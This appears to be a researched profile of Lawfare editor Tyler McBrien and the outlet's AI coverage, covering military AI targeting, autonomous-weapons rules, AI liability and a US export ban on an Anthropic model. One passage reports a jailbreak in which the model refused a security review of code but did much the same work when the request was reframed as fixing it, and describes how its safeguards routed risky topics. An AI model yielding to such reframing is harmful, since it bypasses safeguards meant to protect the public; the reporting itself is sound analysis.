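# Tyler McBrien's Lawfare podcasting and writing on AI governance and security

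## Who is Tyler McBrien, and what is his part in Lawfare's AI coverage?

Tyler McBrien is a journalist and the managing editor of Lawfare, a US publication on law, national security and technology policy. He interviews guests on its daily podcast, joins the panel of its weekly news show, and writes for other magazines and newspapers. Artificial intelligence is one of many subjects in his work, and other people lead Lawfare's coverage of it.

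### Lawfare and its podcasts

The Lawfare Institute publishes Lawfare online under the motto "Hard National Security Choices". Hill (2026), in the recruitment notice *Intern with Lawfare!*, says it publishes articles, podcasts, book reviews, research tools and a daily news roundup. The editorial team publishes analysis by experts in government, universities and policy organisations, so a good deal of the site's content comes from outside contributors.

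The site sorts its material under twelve topics, from armed conflict to terrorism. AI is not one of them, and episodes about it generally go under "Cybersecurity & Tech". AI is also only one of many subjects Lawfare covers. Lawfare's *August 2026* (2026), a newsletter to readers and listeners, opened with a court fight over subpoenas to New York Times reporters, the release of the so-called Fauci Files, and the decline of the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies.

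Lawfare has five podcasts: Lawfare Daily, Rational Security, Scaling Laws, No Bull and Escalation. The first three include the AI discussions relevant to the work of McBrien and his colleagues.

Lawfare Daily, formerly The Lawfare Podcast, is the interview show. Different staff members host episodes, usually with one or two guests, on any subject in Lawfare's field. In one 2026 episode, senior editor Loren Voss interviewed the writer Jeffrey Stern about his book *The Warhead*.

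Rational Security is a looser show, in which Scott Anderson, a senior editor and Lawfare's general counsel, gathers a few colleagues each week to discuss the national security news. The editions have joke titles. *The "Predestination" Edition*, from 18 June 2026, is typical of the show. It ran for an hour and a quarter, McBrien was one of four people on the panel with Anderson, and the topics included a deal to end the war between the United States and Iran. The panel discusses AI when it is in the news. The panellists speak for themselves, so a view aired on an edition McBrien joined may well be somebody else's.

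Lawfare makes Scaling Laws, its podcast devoted to AI, with the University of Texas School of Law. The podcast is billed as offering interviews with people who develop, regulate and adopt AI, along with quick analysis when AI policy news breaks. Its intended audience includes legislators, law students and people at the AI companies.

A Lawfare episode from August 2026 gives a fair idea of the format. Kevin Frazier, one of the hosts, interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo about *AI 2040: Plan A*, a long scenario that Kokotajlo wrote with colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *AI 2040* recommends a way for governments to delay superintelligence, which Kokotajlo defined as AI that beats the best humans at everything and is also faster and cheaper. Frazier first had Kokotajlo define the basic terms for newcomers, then went through the plan in order, starting with what Congress might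 do in 2027 and 2028. Frazier also gave his own views. He praised the method of testing a policy by writing out year by year how it would play out, and said he would assign *AI 2040* to his students.

That interview ran on the Lawfare Daily feed on 7 August and on the Scaling Laws feed on 11 August. So an AI interview on Lawfare Daily, the show where McBrien does his interviews, may be the work of the Scaling Laws team.

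### McBrien's career

According to his Lawfare staff biography, Tyler McBrien worked as an editor with the Council on Foreign Relations, a US foreign policy think tank. He was a Princeton in Africa Fellow, on a programme that places graduates with organisations in African countries, and worked with Equal Education, a South African group that campaigns for better schools. He has a master's degree in international relations from the University of Chicago.

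His author page at Atmos, a climate and culture magazine that has published him, adds freelance work for the Brennan Center for Justice, the Solutions Journalism Network and Tactical Tech, and puts all of these jobs before his career in journalism. Tactical Tech is a non-profit that studies how digital technology affects society, so it is the nearest thing to technology policy in his early career. But the page doesn't say what he did there, so it is weak evidence of a background in AI. None of these biographies dates the earlier jobs, so their order is also uncertain.

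According to Atmos, McBrien has written for publications including Mother Jones, The Atlantic, The New Republic, Foreign Policy, Slate, the Los Angeles Review of Books and the Washington Post. He has also been a guest on MSNBC, the BBC, Australia's ABC and Canada's CBC Radio. The Intercept's *Tyler McBrien* also lists the New York Times and The Dial among the publications he has written for, and a 2024-25 fellowship with the Law & Justice Journalism Project.

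The biographies also leave out when he joined Lawfare, but it was probably in mid-2022. Lawfare's episode list, *Latest in Rational Security*, describes him as Lawfare's "new Managing Editor" in its entry for "Life After Cassidy", an edition on which he appeared with the show's hosts, Quinta Jurecic and Scott Anderson. The entry has no date, but the title seems to refer to Cassidy Hutchinson, the former White House aide who testified on 28 June 2022 to the congressional committee on the January 6 attack. The edition is also five places before one whose title plays on Mar-a-Lago, Donald Trump's Florida home, which the FBI searched on 8 August 2022. Counting back a week for each edition suggests early July 2022, though he may have started some days or weeks before he was introduced to listeners.

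### Who leads the AI coverage

Two law professors, Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein, built most of Lawfare's AI podcasting. They were the original co-hosts of Scaling Laws and are named on many of its episodes. Frazier, a senior editor at Lawfare, runs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas. Rozenshtein, of the University of Minnesota Law School, was for years Lawfare's research director and a senior editor. In October 2025, Scaling Laws promoted their conversation with Scott Wiener, the California state senator behind two much-debated AI safety bills, SB 1047 and SB 53.

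Early in 2026 the hosts of *Scaling Laws*, Frazier and Rozenshtein, gave a lot of attention to Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic had just released a new "constitution" for Claude, a document of some 20,000 words that sets out the values and character the company wants the model to have and is used directly in its training. On 23 January Jakub Kraus, who was at Lawfare on a Tarbell fellowship for journalists who cover AI, interviewed the two hosts about the document (Kraus, Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026). Four weeks later the hosts discussed it with Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's personality and is one of the people responsible for the document (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026). As lawyers, the hosts had a partly professional interest in it, and the conversation covered analogies with constitutional law, such as how faithfully one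 ought to follow a text.

Other Lawfare staff host AI episodes when the subject falls in their field. Kate Klonick, a law professor at St. John's University and a Lawfare senior editor, joined Frazier on Scaling Laws to interview Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, about how America's approach to AI looks from Europe. Daniel Byman, a Lawfare foreign policy editor who works on terrorism, hosted a *Lawfare Daily* episode on 1 September 2026 with Antonia Juelich (2026) and Tricia Bacon about how groups such as Boko Haram use AI, what problems they have with it, and how governments use it against them.

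The hosts of *Scaling Laws* had changed by the autumn of 2026. On 29 September, Frazier led a *Lawfare Daily* discussion with Nat Purser (2026) and others about recent developments in AI risk, including President Trump's announcement of an "AI Force" and an AI czar. The episode description introduces another participant, the New York assemblyman Alex Bores, as a co-host of *Scaling Laws*, an unusual role for a sitting legislator because the show covers AI legislation. *Scaling Laws* was still running in December, when Drew (2026) discussed how journalists who cover AI help to hold the industry to account.

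### Rozenshtein's move to Anthropic

Rozenshtein, meanwhile, had gone to work for Anthropic, one of the companies he covered. The University of Minnesota Law School's *News and Media Relations* page reports that he took a leave of absence to join the company's Rule of Law team. The item is undated, so his start date has to be inferred from the surrounding material.

On 18 June 2026, Rational Security still introduced Alan Rozenshtein as Lawfare's research director. At about that time, University of Minnesota Law School's *Faculty News & Honors* announced his appointment as associate dean for research and intellectual life, to begin in July. Institute for Law & AI's undated profile, *Prof Alan Z. Rozenshtein*, describes him as a member of technical staff at Anthropic, a professor on leave, and a contributing editor at Lawfare. So he probably moved to Anthropic after mid-June 2026. Bores co-hosted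 Scaling Laws in late September, which is weak evidence that Rozenshtein had moved by then.

Even the June date is slightly uncertain, because podcast introductions can lag behind people's jobs. Rozenshtein still gives his old titles in the recorded opening to the Kokotajlo interview, which was released in August, but Scaling Laws is described there as a new series, so he evidently recorded it well before then. Lawfare's website can mislead in the opposite direction. Frazier, Rozenshtein and Labenz (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, dates from 3 February 2026, yet the biography beneath it lists Rozenshtein at Anthropic. Lawfare seems to have updated the biography since, and a reader who took that page at face value would conclude that he worked at Anthropic when he interviewed Askell later that month.

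The available dates indicate that McBrien was not yet working at Anthropic when he produced this coverage. The two episodes on Claude's constitution came out roughly four months or more before the earliest likely date of his move. So did his February commentary on what the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over private industry, would allow the government to do to Anthropic. The dates don't show when he and the company began talking about a job. His new title at Lawfare, "contributing editor", suggests a looser tie to the publication, which also uses that title for people whose main job is elsewhere, such as Ariane Tabatabai, a vice president at the Chicago Council on Global Affairs.

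### What a managing editor can take credit for

Tyler McBrien is Lawfare's managing editor. At most American publications, the managing editor runs the daily work of commissioning, editing and publishing articles, while an editor in chief sets the direction. Lawfare's hierarchy looks similar, as its masthead also lists Benjamin Wittes as editor in chief, Natalie Orpett as executive editor, and Peter Beck and Katherine Pompilio as associate editors. The masthead doesn't show how Wittes, Orpett and McBrien split the commissioning and editing, or who has the final say on an article.

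Lawfare has two foreign policy editors and a book review editor, but nobody whose editorial title covers AI. The same editors presumably handle AI articles and everything else, so McBrien has probably edited at least one.

But that is a guess about how an office works, and it is not enough to credit him with any particular decision. His biographies at Lawfare, Atmos and The Intercept mention no AI series that he started and no AI article that he commissioned. Frazier, Rozenshtein, Klonick, Kraus and Byman hosted the AI episodes described above. His public work for Lawfare does not lean towards AI either. In May 2026, for example, he joined Wittes and senior editor Roger Parloff to take questions from paying supporters about immigration policy and the lawsuits over mandatory detention.

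McBrien can fairly take credit for the AI work he did under his own name: interviews such as the one with the defence researcher Lauren Kahn, his remarks on Rational Security, and his magazine writing.

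## What have his interviews on AI and national security covered?

McBrien's main interview on AI is about its use in war. On 1 March 2024 he spoke to Lauren Kahn, a senior research analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), about autonomous weapons, AI targeting and what governments should do about them. It seems to be the only interview on military AI that he has hosted, though Lawfare's large archive may include others. He has also hosted at least two interviews about immigration enforcement in which technology plays some part.

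### The interview with Lauren Kahn

The war in Gaza prompted *Governing the Use of Autonomous Weapons and AI in Warfare* (McBrien, Kahn and Patja, 2024). After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, the Israeli military began an air campaign that struck more than 22,000 targets by mid-December. It said it had used an AI system it calls "The Gospel" to select many of them. According to the interview, militaries had used AI on the battlefield before, but the high number of civilian casualties worried many people.

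The Israeli figures come to a little over 300 targets a day. They don't show how many of those targets the software picked, or whether its picks led to more civilian deaths than the ones analysts found themselves. So the figures are a good reason to examine AI targeting closely, but weak evidence that AI caused the deaths.

Lawfare published the episode with a short summary and no transcript. In the summary, Lawfare says that McBrien and Kahn ran through "a few nightmare scenarios", without describing them, and that she remained hopeful about responsible uses of AI in defence. The summary includes none of McBrien's questions, so readers have to listen to the recording to learn where he pressed her and where he let an answer go. Its friendly tone doesn't suggest a hostile interview, but Lawfare wrote it to attract listeners.

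Kahn's side of the interview is easier to reconstruct because she had recently set out her views in two articles. *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* (Kahn, 2023) proposed an agreement between states on accidents involving autonomous systems. *How the United States Can Set International Norms* (Kahn, 2024) appeared on Lawfare's site six weeks before the interview. The conversation evidently drew on the first article, since Lawfare's summary linked the words "ground rules" to it. Kahn may still have put some points differently to McBrien.

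### Autonomous weapons and AI targeting systems

The Gospel is an AI targeting system, although the episode's title mentions autonomous weapons. It sorts intelligence data and proposes targets, which people may then approve or reject. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. An example would be a drone that searches an area for tanks and dives at the first one it recognises.

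This matters for regulation because a treaty against weapons that attack on their own would not cover The Gospel if an officer approved each strike. But an officer who has to review hundreds of proposals may come to trust the software and check few of them closely, leaving little practical difference between the two kinds of system.

Kahn's answer was to look at how a military uses a system. In the only passage from the interview that CSET quoted, she said that people should discuss these systems "more in the context in which they're being used". Her reasons were that the systems vary widely, from drones that fly alongside human pilots to tools for surveillance and targeting, and that some start out as commercial products that a military later adapts.

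In her Lawfare article, Kahn compared AI to electricity or the combustion engine rather than to a specific weapon such as a Patriot missile. Militaries use AI for payroll, maintenance and recruiting as well as for finding targets. Applying the same rules to all of these would be silly, so I think most readers will accept her point.

It does make rules harder to enforce, though. Outsiders can count missiles, but to judge the context in which software was used, they need to know what it did, who checked its output and how long they took, and militaries rarely publish that information.

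### The rules Kahn had to work with

Kahn's Lawfare article focuses mainly on two sets of US rules. One is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. It restricts autonomous weapons without banning them, by requiring that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. It applies only to the US military.

The Pentagon updated the directive in early 2023, and Duke University's *The law and the U.S.’ new declaration on military uses of AI* (2023) quotes the department presenting the update as proof of its global leadership. Kahn praised the United States for adopting the policy early and openly, but thought it had missed an opportunity to urge other countries to adopt something similar. The Pentagon's main forum for sharing good practice with other militaries, the AI Partnership for Defense, had only 16 member countries.

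The other is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the US government launched in The Hague in February 2023. It lists principles that states can endorse, but it has no legal force. It had 31 endorsers in November 2023 and 49 by the time of Kahn's article, including Singapore and Malawi.

Kahn valued the declaration mostly because it covers every military use of AI. Other international efforts either left out military AI, as the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 did, or dealt only with lethal autonomous weapons. Vergun (2024), in *The U.S. Department of Defense and AI*, likewise notes that military AI includes systems that support decisions as well as weapons. So the principles apply to software like The Gospel, at least when a state that has endorsed them uses it.

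The United States revised the text during 2023, cutting twelve principles to ten. The original principles included calls for auditable methods and a clearly defined purpose for each system. The revision added a passage on automation bias, people's tendency to trust machines too much and defer to them, and dropped the provision on nuclear weapons decisions. Kahn wanted the nuclear powers to make a separate commitment to keep humans in control of those decisions. She thought this could be easy to achieve because the United States, France and Britain already did so in practice.

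Lawfare's summary doesn't show whether she named the directive or the declaration to McBrien. She very probably mentioned the declaration, because she had just written an article about it.

### Small steps or a ban

According to Lawfare's summary, Kahn favoured confidence-building measures and other incremental steps over an all-out ban. Confidence-building measures are limited steps that states take with one another, such as sharing information or agreeing rules of conduct, to reduce the risk of accidents or misunderstandings.

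Kahn argues that unreliable AI could start a conflict by accident. A system can work perfectly in tests but behave strangely in the field because its training data were too limited or an enemy tampered with them. If one state's drone strays over a border and fires, the other state can't see inside the system and may mistake the malfunction for an attack. Its response could then lead to fighting. States can reduce this risk by testing such systems properly and telling each other beforehand how they use them.

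Kahn's model was the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline, agreed in 1972 on how their warships should behave when they met at sea, and in 1975 joined other states in promising to give notice of large troop movements. Each measure dealt with a small part of the problem, and Kahn thought they worked because they reinforced one another. The Autonomous Incidents Agreement she proposed in 2023 would copy the 1972 agreement on warships. It would give states basic guidelines and a procedure to follow when an autonomous system is involved in an accident, with ways for both sides to back down.

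She doesn't argue directly against a ban in her Lawfare article, but her views suggest reasons to doubt one. If AI is a general-purpose technology developed largely by private companies, governments can't restrict it as they might a type of missile. Experts had also been discussing lethal autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2013 without agreeing on rules, while states could take small steps immediately.

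Her remedy doesn't fit the occasion of the interview very well. Hotlines and incident agreements stop states from starting wars with each other by accident. People being bombed in Gaza faced a different danger, from a military that was using its software deliberately. The declaration's principles on automation bias and protecting civilians bear on Gaza more directly, but it relies on each military to hold itself to them. This would have been a good point for McBrien to press.

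The campaign group Human Rights Watch has long called for a pre-emptive international ban on autonomous weapons. Lawfare had covered the dispute well before 2024, as an early episode of its podcast, *A Panel Discussion on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, included Tom Malinowski, a member of the group's staff. The group made its case in a 2012 report, *Losing Humanity*. The laws of war require an attacker to tell civilians from soldiers and to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain. *Losing Humanity* argued that machines couldn't make these judgments and that they lack the compassion that sometimes stops a soldier from firing. It also argued that if an autonomous weapon killed people unlawfully, there might be nobody to hold responsible, because the commander didn't choose the target and the programmer couldn't have foreseen it.

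The argument about responsibility seems the strongest of these. Machines may get much better at telling soldiers from civilians, and perhaps already have, but they still can't stand trial. Kahn conceded in a 2023 article that autonomous systems raise "thorny questions of accountability". But describing the benefits of a ban doesn't help anyone if a ban is unattainable, and militaries that have already fielded such weapons are unlikely to give them up.

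One can doubt that a ban is realistic and still want firmer rules than Kahn's. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published such a view the day before McBrien's interview (CNAS, 2024). It argued that the use of a drone made by a company called Saker showed that time to regulate autonomous weapons was running out, and that competition would probably end in wars fought at machine speed and beyond human control. It therefore called for an urgent international agreement on practical limits, even without a total ban. Whether Kahn's approach is enough depends a lot on how much time there is, since norms built from small steps take years to form.

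### Maven in the Iran war

The US war with Iran in 2026 was a much larger test of AI targeting. The Pentagon used Maven, a system from the software company Palantir. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, discussed Maven with host Kate Klonick on Lawfare Daily that July, in *AI Targeting Systems Are Coming* (Klonick, Feldstein and Patja, 2026). He describes it as software that combines streams of data and lets a user click through the stages from identifying a target to authorising a strike. So it is a targeting system like The Gospel, and a person still makes the final decision.

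Klonick said that over about 38 days the United States struck 13,000 targets, and the Pentagon's use of Maven rose by more than 4,000 percent, to some 20 billion tokens a day (tokens are the small pieces of text that AI models process). That is roughly 340 targets a day, only slightly more than Israel's rate in Gaza in late 2023, though the two militaries may count targets differently. The comparison suggests that the pace that alarmed people at the time of McBrien's interview has become something like normal for a rich military with this kind of software. The token count shows how heavily the Pentagon used AI, but it is little evidence of how many targets the AI found or whether they were the right ones. Feldstein said it was still too early to know whether the United States had struck the right targets.

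His main argument was that other countries won't catch up quickly, because an AI model is a small part of what they would need:

- **Surveillance.** Targets such as generals and missile batteries move, so the system needs a constant supply of satellite images, intercepted calls and social media posts. Feldstein doubted that anyone vets much of this before it goes in.
- **Training for the terrain.** When the US military was developing Maven, models that succeeded 70 percent of the time in places like Afghanistan fell below 30 percent in places like the Philippines, where there is dense forest.
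- **Computing power.** Israel was intercepting around a million Palestinian phone calls a day and ran out of room on its own servers. It turned to Microsoft, which stored the data in the Netherlands and Ireland. A separate Israeli cloud contract with Google and Amazon, signed in 2021, was worth $1.2 billion.

A country also needs a command structure that can act on the results, and the weapons to carry out the strikes. Feldstein expected complete systems like Maven to remain limited to a small group of capable militaries for the near future.

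Feldstein and Kahn were mostly talking about different things, though they seem to contradict each other. Kahn wrote in 2024 that a broad range of AI capabilities would probably spread quickly, to armed groups as well as states. Feldstein agreed that there would be a big push for AI on individual devices, such as drones, but thought the whole apparatus would spread slowly. Both can be right, in which case autonomous weapons may reach many countries well before good targeting systems do.

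The Philippines result also supports Kahn's warning that AI can work well in one setting and fail in another. Slow spread should help her approach, because a handful of governments can agree on how they use targeting software more easily than a hundred can, and the Cold War measures began with two superpowers. But the few governments that have the software also have the most to lose from limits. The United States led the drive for the political declaration and then used Maven in the Iran war. Nothing in the principles as Kahn described them forbade that, which shows how much they leave to each military's judgment.

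The concern about automation bias has held up. In March 2026, ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* featured Michael Horowitz, who had overseen the Pentagon office that rewrote Directive 3000.09. The host concluded from the conversation that generals who trust their dashboards too much are a greater danger than killer drones. If so, the passage added to the declaration in 2023 is more important than it looked, and a ban on autonomous weapons would be a partial answer at best.

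Kahn's hopes for the private sector have fared less well. In 2023, Kahn thought companies seemed willing to regulate themselves to some extent, but a willing company may still find that its largest customer objects. By April 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic were in open conflict over where to draw the line on autonomous weapons, as Hendrix (2026) recounts in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*.

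### The talks at the United Nations

When McBrien interviewed Kahn in January 2024, the talks at the United Nations had gone on for a decade and were still open-ended. The UN expert group works by consensus, so a single government can block a text, and the United States and Russia have both resisted binding rules. The latest UN resolution Kahn could cite called on member states to submit their views.

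So Kahn had good reason not to wait for a ban. She also saw the UN talks as compatible with her own approach, writing in the same article that they reinforced the declaration's principles and could show how to apply them to one class of systems.

But supporters of a ban can fairly answer that small steps didn't produce much restraint over the same years either. Even a treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover the kind of system that prompted McBrien's interview, in which case the only international rules for it would be voluntary principles and the general laws of war.

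### McBrien's other interviews on technology

McBrien's colleagues hosted several 2026 episodes of Lawfare Daily that a listener might expect him to have hosted, including those with Juelich on terrorist groups and Purser on AI risk. Klonick interviewed the guests in *How to Design a Better AI Regulator* (Klonick, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026).

McBrien's own technology interviews since the one with Kahn have been about immigration. *The Dangers of Privatized, Automated Immigration Enforcement* (McBrien, Sharma and Patja, 2026), from 30 April 2026, is the more relevant one. In it, he talks to Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham and a contributing editor at Lawfare, about a forthcoming law review article, "Immigration Enforcement Intermediaries". Sharma calls the US system of immigration enforcement "a code-based Leviathan" with a veneer of legal legitimacy.

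Sharma and her co-authors expand on the argument in *Why Palantir's ImmigrationOS Endangers Democracy and the Rule of Law*, published by Tech Policy Press. They argue that private technology vendors have become a third governing power in immigration, between the federal government and the states. By turning policy into code, the vendors help determine whom the government flags, detains and deports. The article focuses on ImmigrationOS, a platform for automating enforcement from end to end.

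Palantir makes both ImmigrationOS and Maven, which raise the same worry about responsibility. If an official acts on something a company's software flagged, it may be unclear who made the decision and whom the affected person can challenge. Klonick asked Feldstein a similar question about the American companies behind Israel's targeting, and he said there was no easy answer. Immigration cases offer more ways to look for one, because a person facing deportation can sometimes go to court and the target of an air strike can't.

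Technology is at most a side theme in the other interview, Lawfare's *‘Deportation, Inc.’ and the Rise of the Immigration Enforcement Economy* (2025). On 19 December 2025, McBrien spoke to four guests about the business of deportation, the subject of a video series that Lawfare and the research group SITU had released. They discussed why the government pays outside companies to do this work. One guest, Paromita Shah of the legal group Just Futures Law, said the head of Immigration and Customs Enforcement wanted deportation to run like Amazon Prime, but with human beings. Her complaint was about corporate interests in detention and did not depend on the use of AI.

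## What has he said or written about AI and technology policy himself?

McBrien has said little about AI himself, and he doesn't seem to have published an article mainly about it. His clearest remarks come from a July 2026 interview with the philosopher Carissa Véliz. He has also joined Rational Security panels that discussed AI, where panellists can give opinions that interviewers normally keep to themselves.

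### The ban on Claude Fable 5

On 18 June 2026, McBrien was on a *Rational Security* panel that discussed an unusual government order against Anthropic (Anderson, Curlee and colleagues, 2026). Days after the company released its Claude Fable 5 model to the public, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using it. Anthropic then disabled the model worldwide. The rest of the episode dealt with the deal to end the Iran war and with Havana syndrome, the unexplained ailments of some US spies and diplomats.

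According to Uren (2026), in *Anthropic Lacks Emotional Intelligence*, Anthropic released the model early in the week of 8 June and withdrew it by that Friday. Anthropic also withdrew a sister model, Mythos 5.

Commerce restricted Fable 5, which customers used over the internet without getting a copy, through an export control. Export controls limit the access that foreign countries or foreign nationals have to goods, software or technology. Under US law an export doesn't have to cross a border, so these controls can apply to people inside the United States. If an engineer in Texas shows controlled technology to a colleague who is a Chinese citizen, the law generally treats that as an export to China, called a deemed export, unless the colleague is a permanent US resident.

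Export rules are harder to apply to remote use. The Commerce Department had long held that a company doesn't export software merely by letting a foreign customer run it on the company's servers. So to control a hosted model, a government has to restrict something else. It can treat the model's answers as the export, since they may contain controlled technical information, or it can restrict access to the model itself, as the Fable 5 order did.

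Anthropic probably couldn't have obeyed the order at first without shutting out everyone, including Americans, because it couldn't yet check every user's citizenship. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, and an internet address shows only roughly where a customer is.

The administration said Anthropic had recklessly refused to fix a dangerous jailbreak, an input that makes an AI model do what its safeguards should prevent. Anthropic called the flaw narrow and not serious, and said the order was a misunderstanding.

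A jailbreak of Fable 5 mattered more than usual because it would give the user something close to Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to a select group of cyber defenders. Risky Business, which produces Uren's newsletter, explained that the two were the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had far fewer safeguards. When a user asked Fable 5 about cybersecurity, chemistry, biology or copying the model, its safeguards passed the question to Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model.

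The jailbreak sounds fairly mild. According to the episode notes for Security Conversations' *Katie Moussouris on the Anthropic Export-Control Mess*, it came from a then-unpublished Amazon paper. Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, had read the paper because Anthropic asked for her opinion. She said Anthropic wasn't paying her. In her account, which Willison (2026) relays in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers gave the models some code with known flaws and some with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the results into scripts that test the repairs.

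Moussouris told The Atlantic, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), that this was "the model working as intended" for cyberdefence. That seems mostly right, since programmers fix bugs all the time and a coding model that refused to fix the dangerous ones would be a poor tool. But the government did have a point, because Fable 5 turned down a request and then did much of the same work when the researchers described it differently. A script that checks a repair by triggering the flaw is also close to an attack. However, the researchers already knew about the flaws or had planted them, so the test is weak evidence that Fable 5 would help anyone find new ones.

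The researchers had also tried the task on Opus, an older model. If Opus could do the same work, banning the newer model would have protected very little.

Other security specialists also objected. In *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, Hendrix interviewed Stamos, the former Facebook security chief, who had organised an open letter asking the administration to reverse the order. The order also took Mythos 5 away from the defenders who had been using it, even though it was meant to improve security.

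The ban kept Anthropic out of the public market only briefly, and by December 2026 the public could use a successor, Claude Fable 5.2. Commerce may have dropped its demands, or Anthropic may have met them with stronger safeguards, but the release alone doesn't show which.

McBrien's own view is much less clear. Lawfare's summary of the edition gives the government's position and Anthropic's, but it doesn't attribute an argument about Fable 5 to him or to anyone else on the panel, including Alan Rozenshtein, who later went to work for Anthropic. The summary presents the order as part of a trend, suggesting that Washington was applying export controls to AI more widely and that its relations with Anthropic were getting worse. McBrien may have agreed, but the only opinion the summary attributes to him is a recommendation for a podcast called *A Whole Other Country*.

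### Treating AI like a wild animal

McBrien was a judge on an earlier edition of *Rational Security*, on 5 September 2024, which marked three years of the relaunched show with a contest (Rozenshtein, Jurecic and colleagues, 2024). The hosts, Rozenshtein, Quinta Jurecic and Scott Anderson, pitched their most provocative opinions to McBrien, Molly Reynolds and Natalie Orpett. One was that we should treat AI systems "like the wild animals they are".

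Lawfare's summary doesn't name the host who proposed this or give McBrien's verdict. The best guess is Rozenshtein, because he worked on technology policy.

Lawyers had made the comparison before, usually with the common law rule on wild animals in mind. Under that rule, people who keep wild animals are strictly liable for the injuries those animals cause, which means they must pay even if they were careful. In an English case from 1957, a small dog frightened a circus elephant, which knocked down a booth and injured a performer. The judge accepted that the elephant was no more dangerous than a cow, but he made the circus pay because elephants as a species count as dangerous.

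The rule for dogs and other domestic animals is more lenient. Traditionally, the owner is strictly liable only after learning that the particular animal is dangerous. Otherwise the victim has to prove negligence, a failure to take reasonable care.

To see what difference this would make for AI, imagine a landlord who uses an AI agent to run a building's heating. One freezing night, the agent turns off the heat in an empty flat to save money. A pipe bursts, and the water does $40,000 of damage to the shop next door.

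Under negligence, the shopkeeper has to show that the landlord did something a careful person wouldn't have done, such as ignoring a warning or never setting a minimum temperature. If the landlord bought a well-regarded product, tested it and had no reason to expect a flood, the shopkeeper will probably lose and bear the $40,000 loss. The shopkeeper could sue the developer instead, but would then have to find a fault in the product or in the way the company built it. Under strict liability, the shopkeeper only has to show that the landlord's agent caused the flood.

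The rules also affect whether people use the agent at all. Suppose that each year one landlord in a thousand has an accident like this, so the expected damage is $40 per landlord, and that the agent saves each landlord $30 a year. The only reliable precaution costs $200, and a court is unlikely to call it careless to skip a $200 precaution against a $40 risk. So under negligence the landlord uses the agent and keeps the $30, while the neighbours bear the $40. Under strict liability the landlord has to pay for the damage, which on average exceeds the saving, and so does better not to use the agent.

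The best argument for the wild-animal rule is that it makes people pay for the risk that remains after they have been careful. With AI agents that risk may be large, since even their developers can't always predict what they will do.

The main objection is that AI is far more useful than tigers. Few people need a tiger, so society loses little if the law makes keeping one expensive. But a hospital might use an AI system that prevents ten injuries for every one it causes. Under strict liability, the hospital would pay for the injuries the system caused and usually get nothing for those it prevented, so it might stop using a system that makes patients safer. AI systems also vary much more than tigers do, so a single rule covering both a spelling checker and an agent that controls a power station would be strange.

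This objection seems strong against a rule for all AI but weaker against one for agents that can do serious damage without supervision. A possible compromise, based on the law on dogs, is to apply strict liability once a company knows its system tends to misbehave.

It is also harder to say who an AI model's keeper is. A circus owns and controls its elephant, but one company may train a model, another build a product on it and a third use the product. The law professor Gabriel Weil discusses how to divide responsibility among them in The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*. He draws on negligence, product liability and the doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities, which imposes strict liability for things like blasting. He would also let courts base punitive damages on the size of the risk a company irresponsibly created, not just the harm that occurred. A minor accident that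 could easily have been a catastrophe might then ruin the company. This would give developers a reason to worry about disasters too large for any company to pay for afterwards, but juries would have to quantify something that never happened.

### His other appearances on the show

McBrien's other editions add little on AI. Lawfare's *Latest in Cybersecurity & Tech* lists "The 'Tornado Kash' Edition" from December 2024, on which he appeared with Anderson, Benjamin Wittes and Eugenia Lostri. The title is a pun on Tornado Cash, a service for hiding the origin of cryptocurrency, and Kash Patel, Trump's choice to lead the FBI. The listing doesn't indicate what McBrien argued. "The 'Tyler's Revenge' Edition", from October 2025, had no segment on AI. According to Lawfare's *Rational Security*, it covered Trump's trip to Asia, the US strikes on suspected drug boats and aid after Hurricane Melissa.

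Anderson seems to turn to colleagues other than McBrien when he devotes a whole edition of *Rational Security* to AI. A week after the Fable 5 discussion, Anderson, Frazier and colleagues (2026) discussed the week's AI news, including a lawsuit over the gas turbines that power a data centre for Elon Musk's company xAI. McBrien wasn't on the panel. He also missed an earlier AI edition, for which Lawfare lists only Anderson, Rozenshtein and Kevin Frazier.

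### The conversation with Carissa Véliz

McBrien's own views are easier to identify in *Prophecy, Prediction, and Power with Carissa Véliz* (McBrien, Véliz and Patja, 2026), a Lawfare Daily episode from 10 July 2026 with a full, automatically generated transcript. Véliz teaches philosophy at Oxford and had just published *Prophecy*, a book on the ethics of prediction. She describes machine learning as a prediction machine, and she thinks AI now plays the role the Oracle of Delphi played in ancient Greece, with tech executives as its prophets.

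Véliz begins by arguing that predictions don't describe the future, though they sound as if they do, because there are no facts about it yet. She draws on the philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out that some sentences perform actions. An official who pronounces a couple married, for example, marries them by saying so. Véliz thinks many predictions work this way. If a financial agency announces that a country is heading for trouble, investors leave and the trouble arrives. Likewise, a tech executive who says that everyone will soon depend on AI may be trying to make that happen.

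McBrien agreed with much of this. He called the book paradigm-shifting, at least for him, and said Western democracies "like to delude themselves" that they have outgrown prophets and oracles. He also picked out Véliz's claim that democracy needs uncertainty, because an election with a known result isn't a real election. He took this to show how closely prediction and power are connected. He said the best way to predict the future is to control it, and he saw the same thing happening in prediction markets, where people bet on events. He had already mentioned manipulation of those markets, where the worry is presumably that someone who can influence an event can also bet on it.

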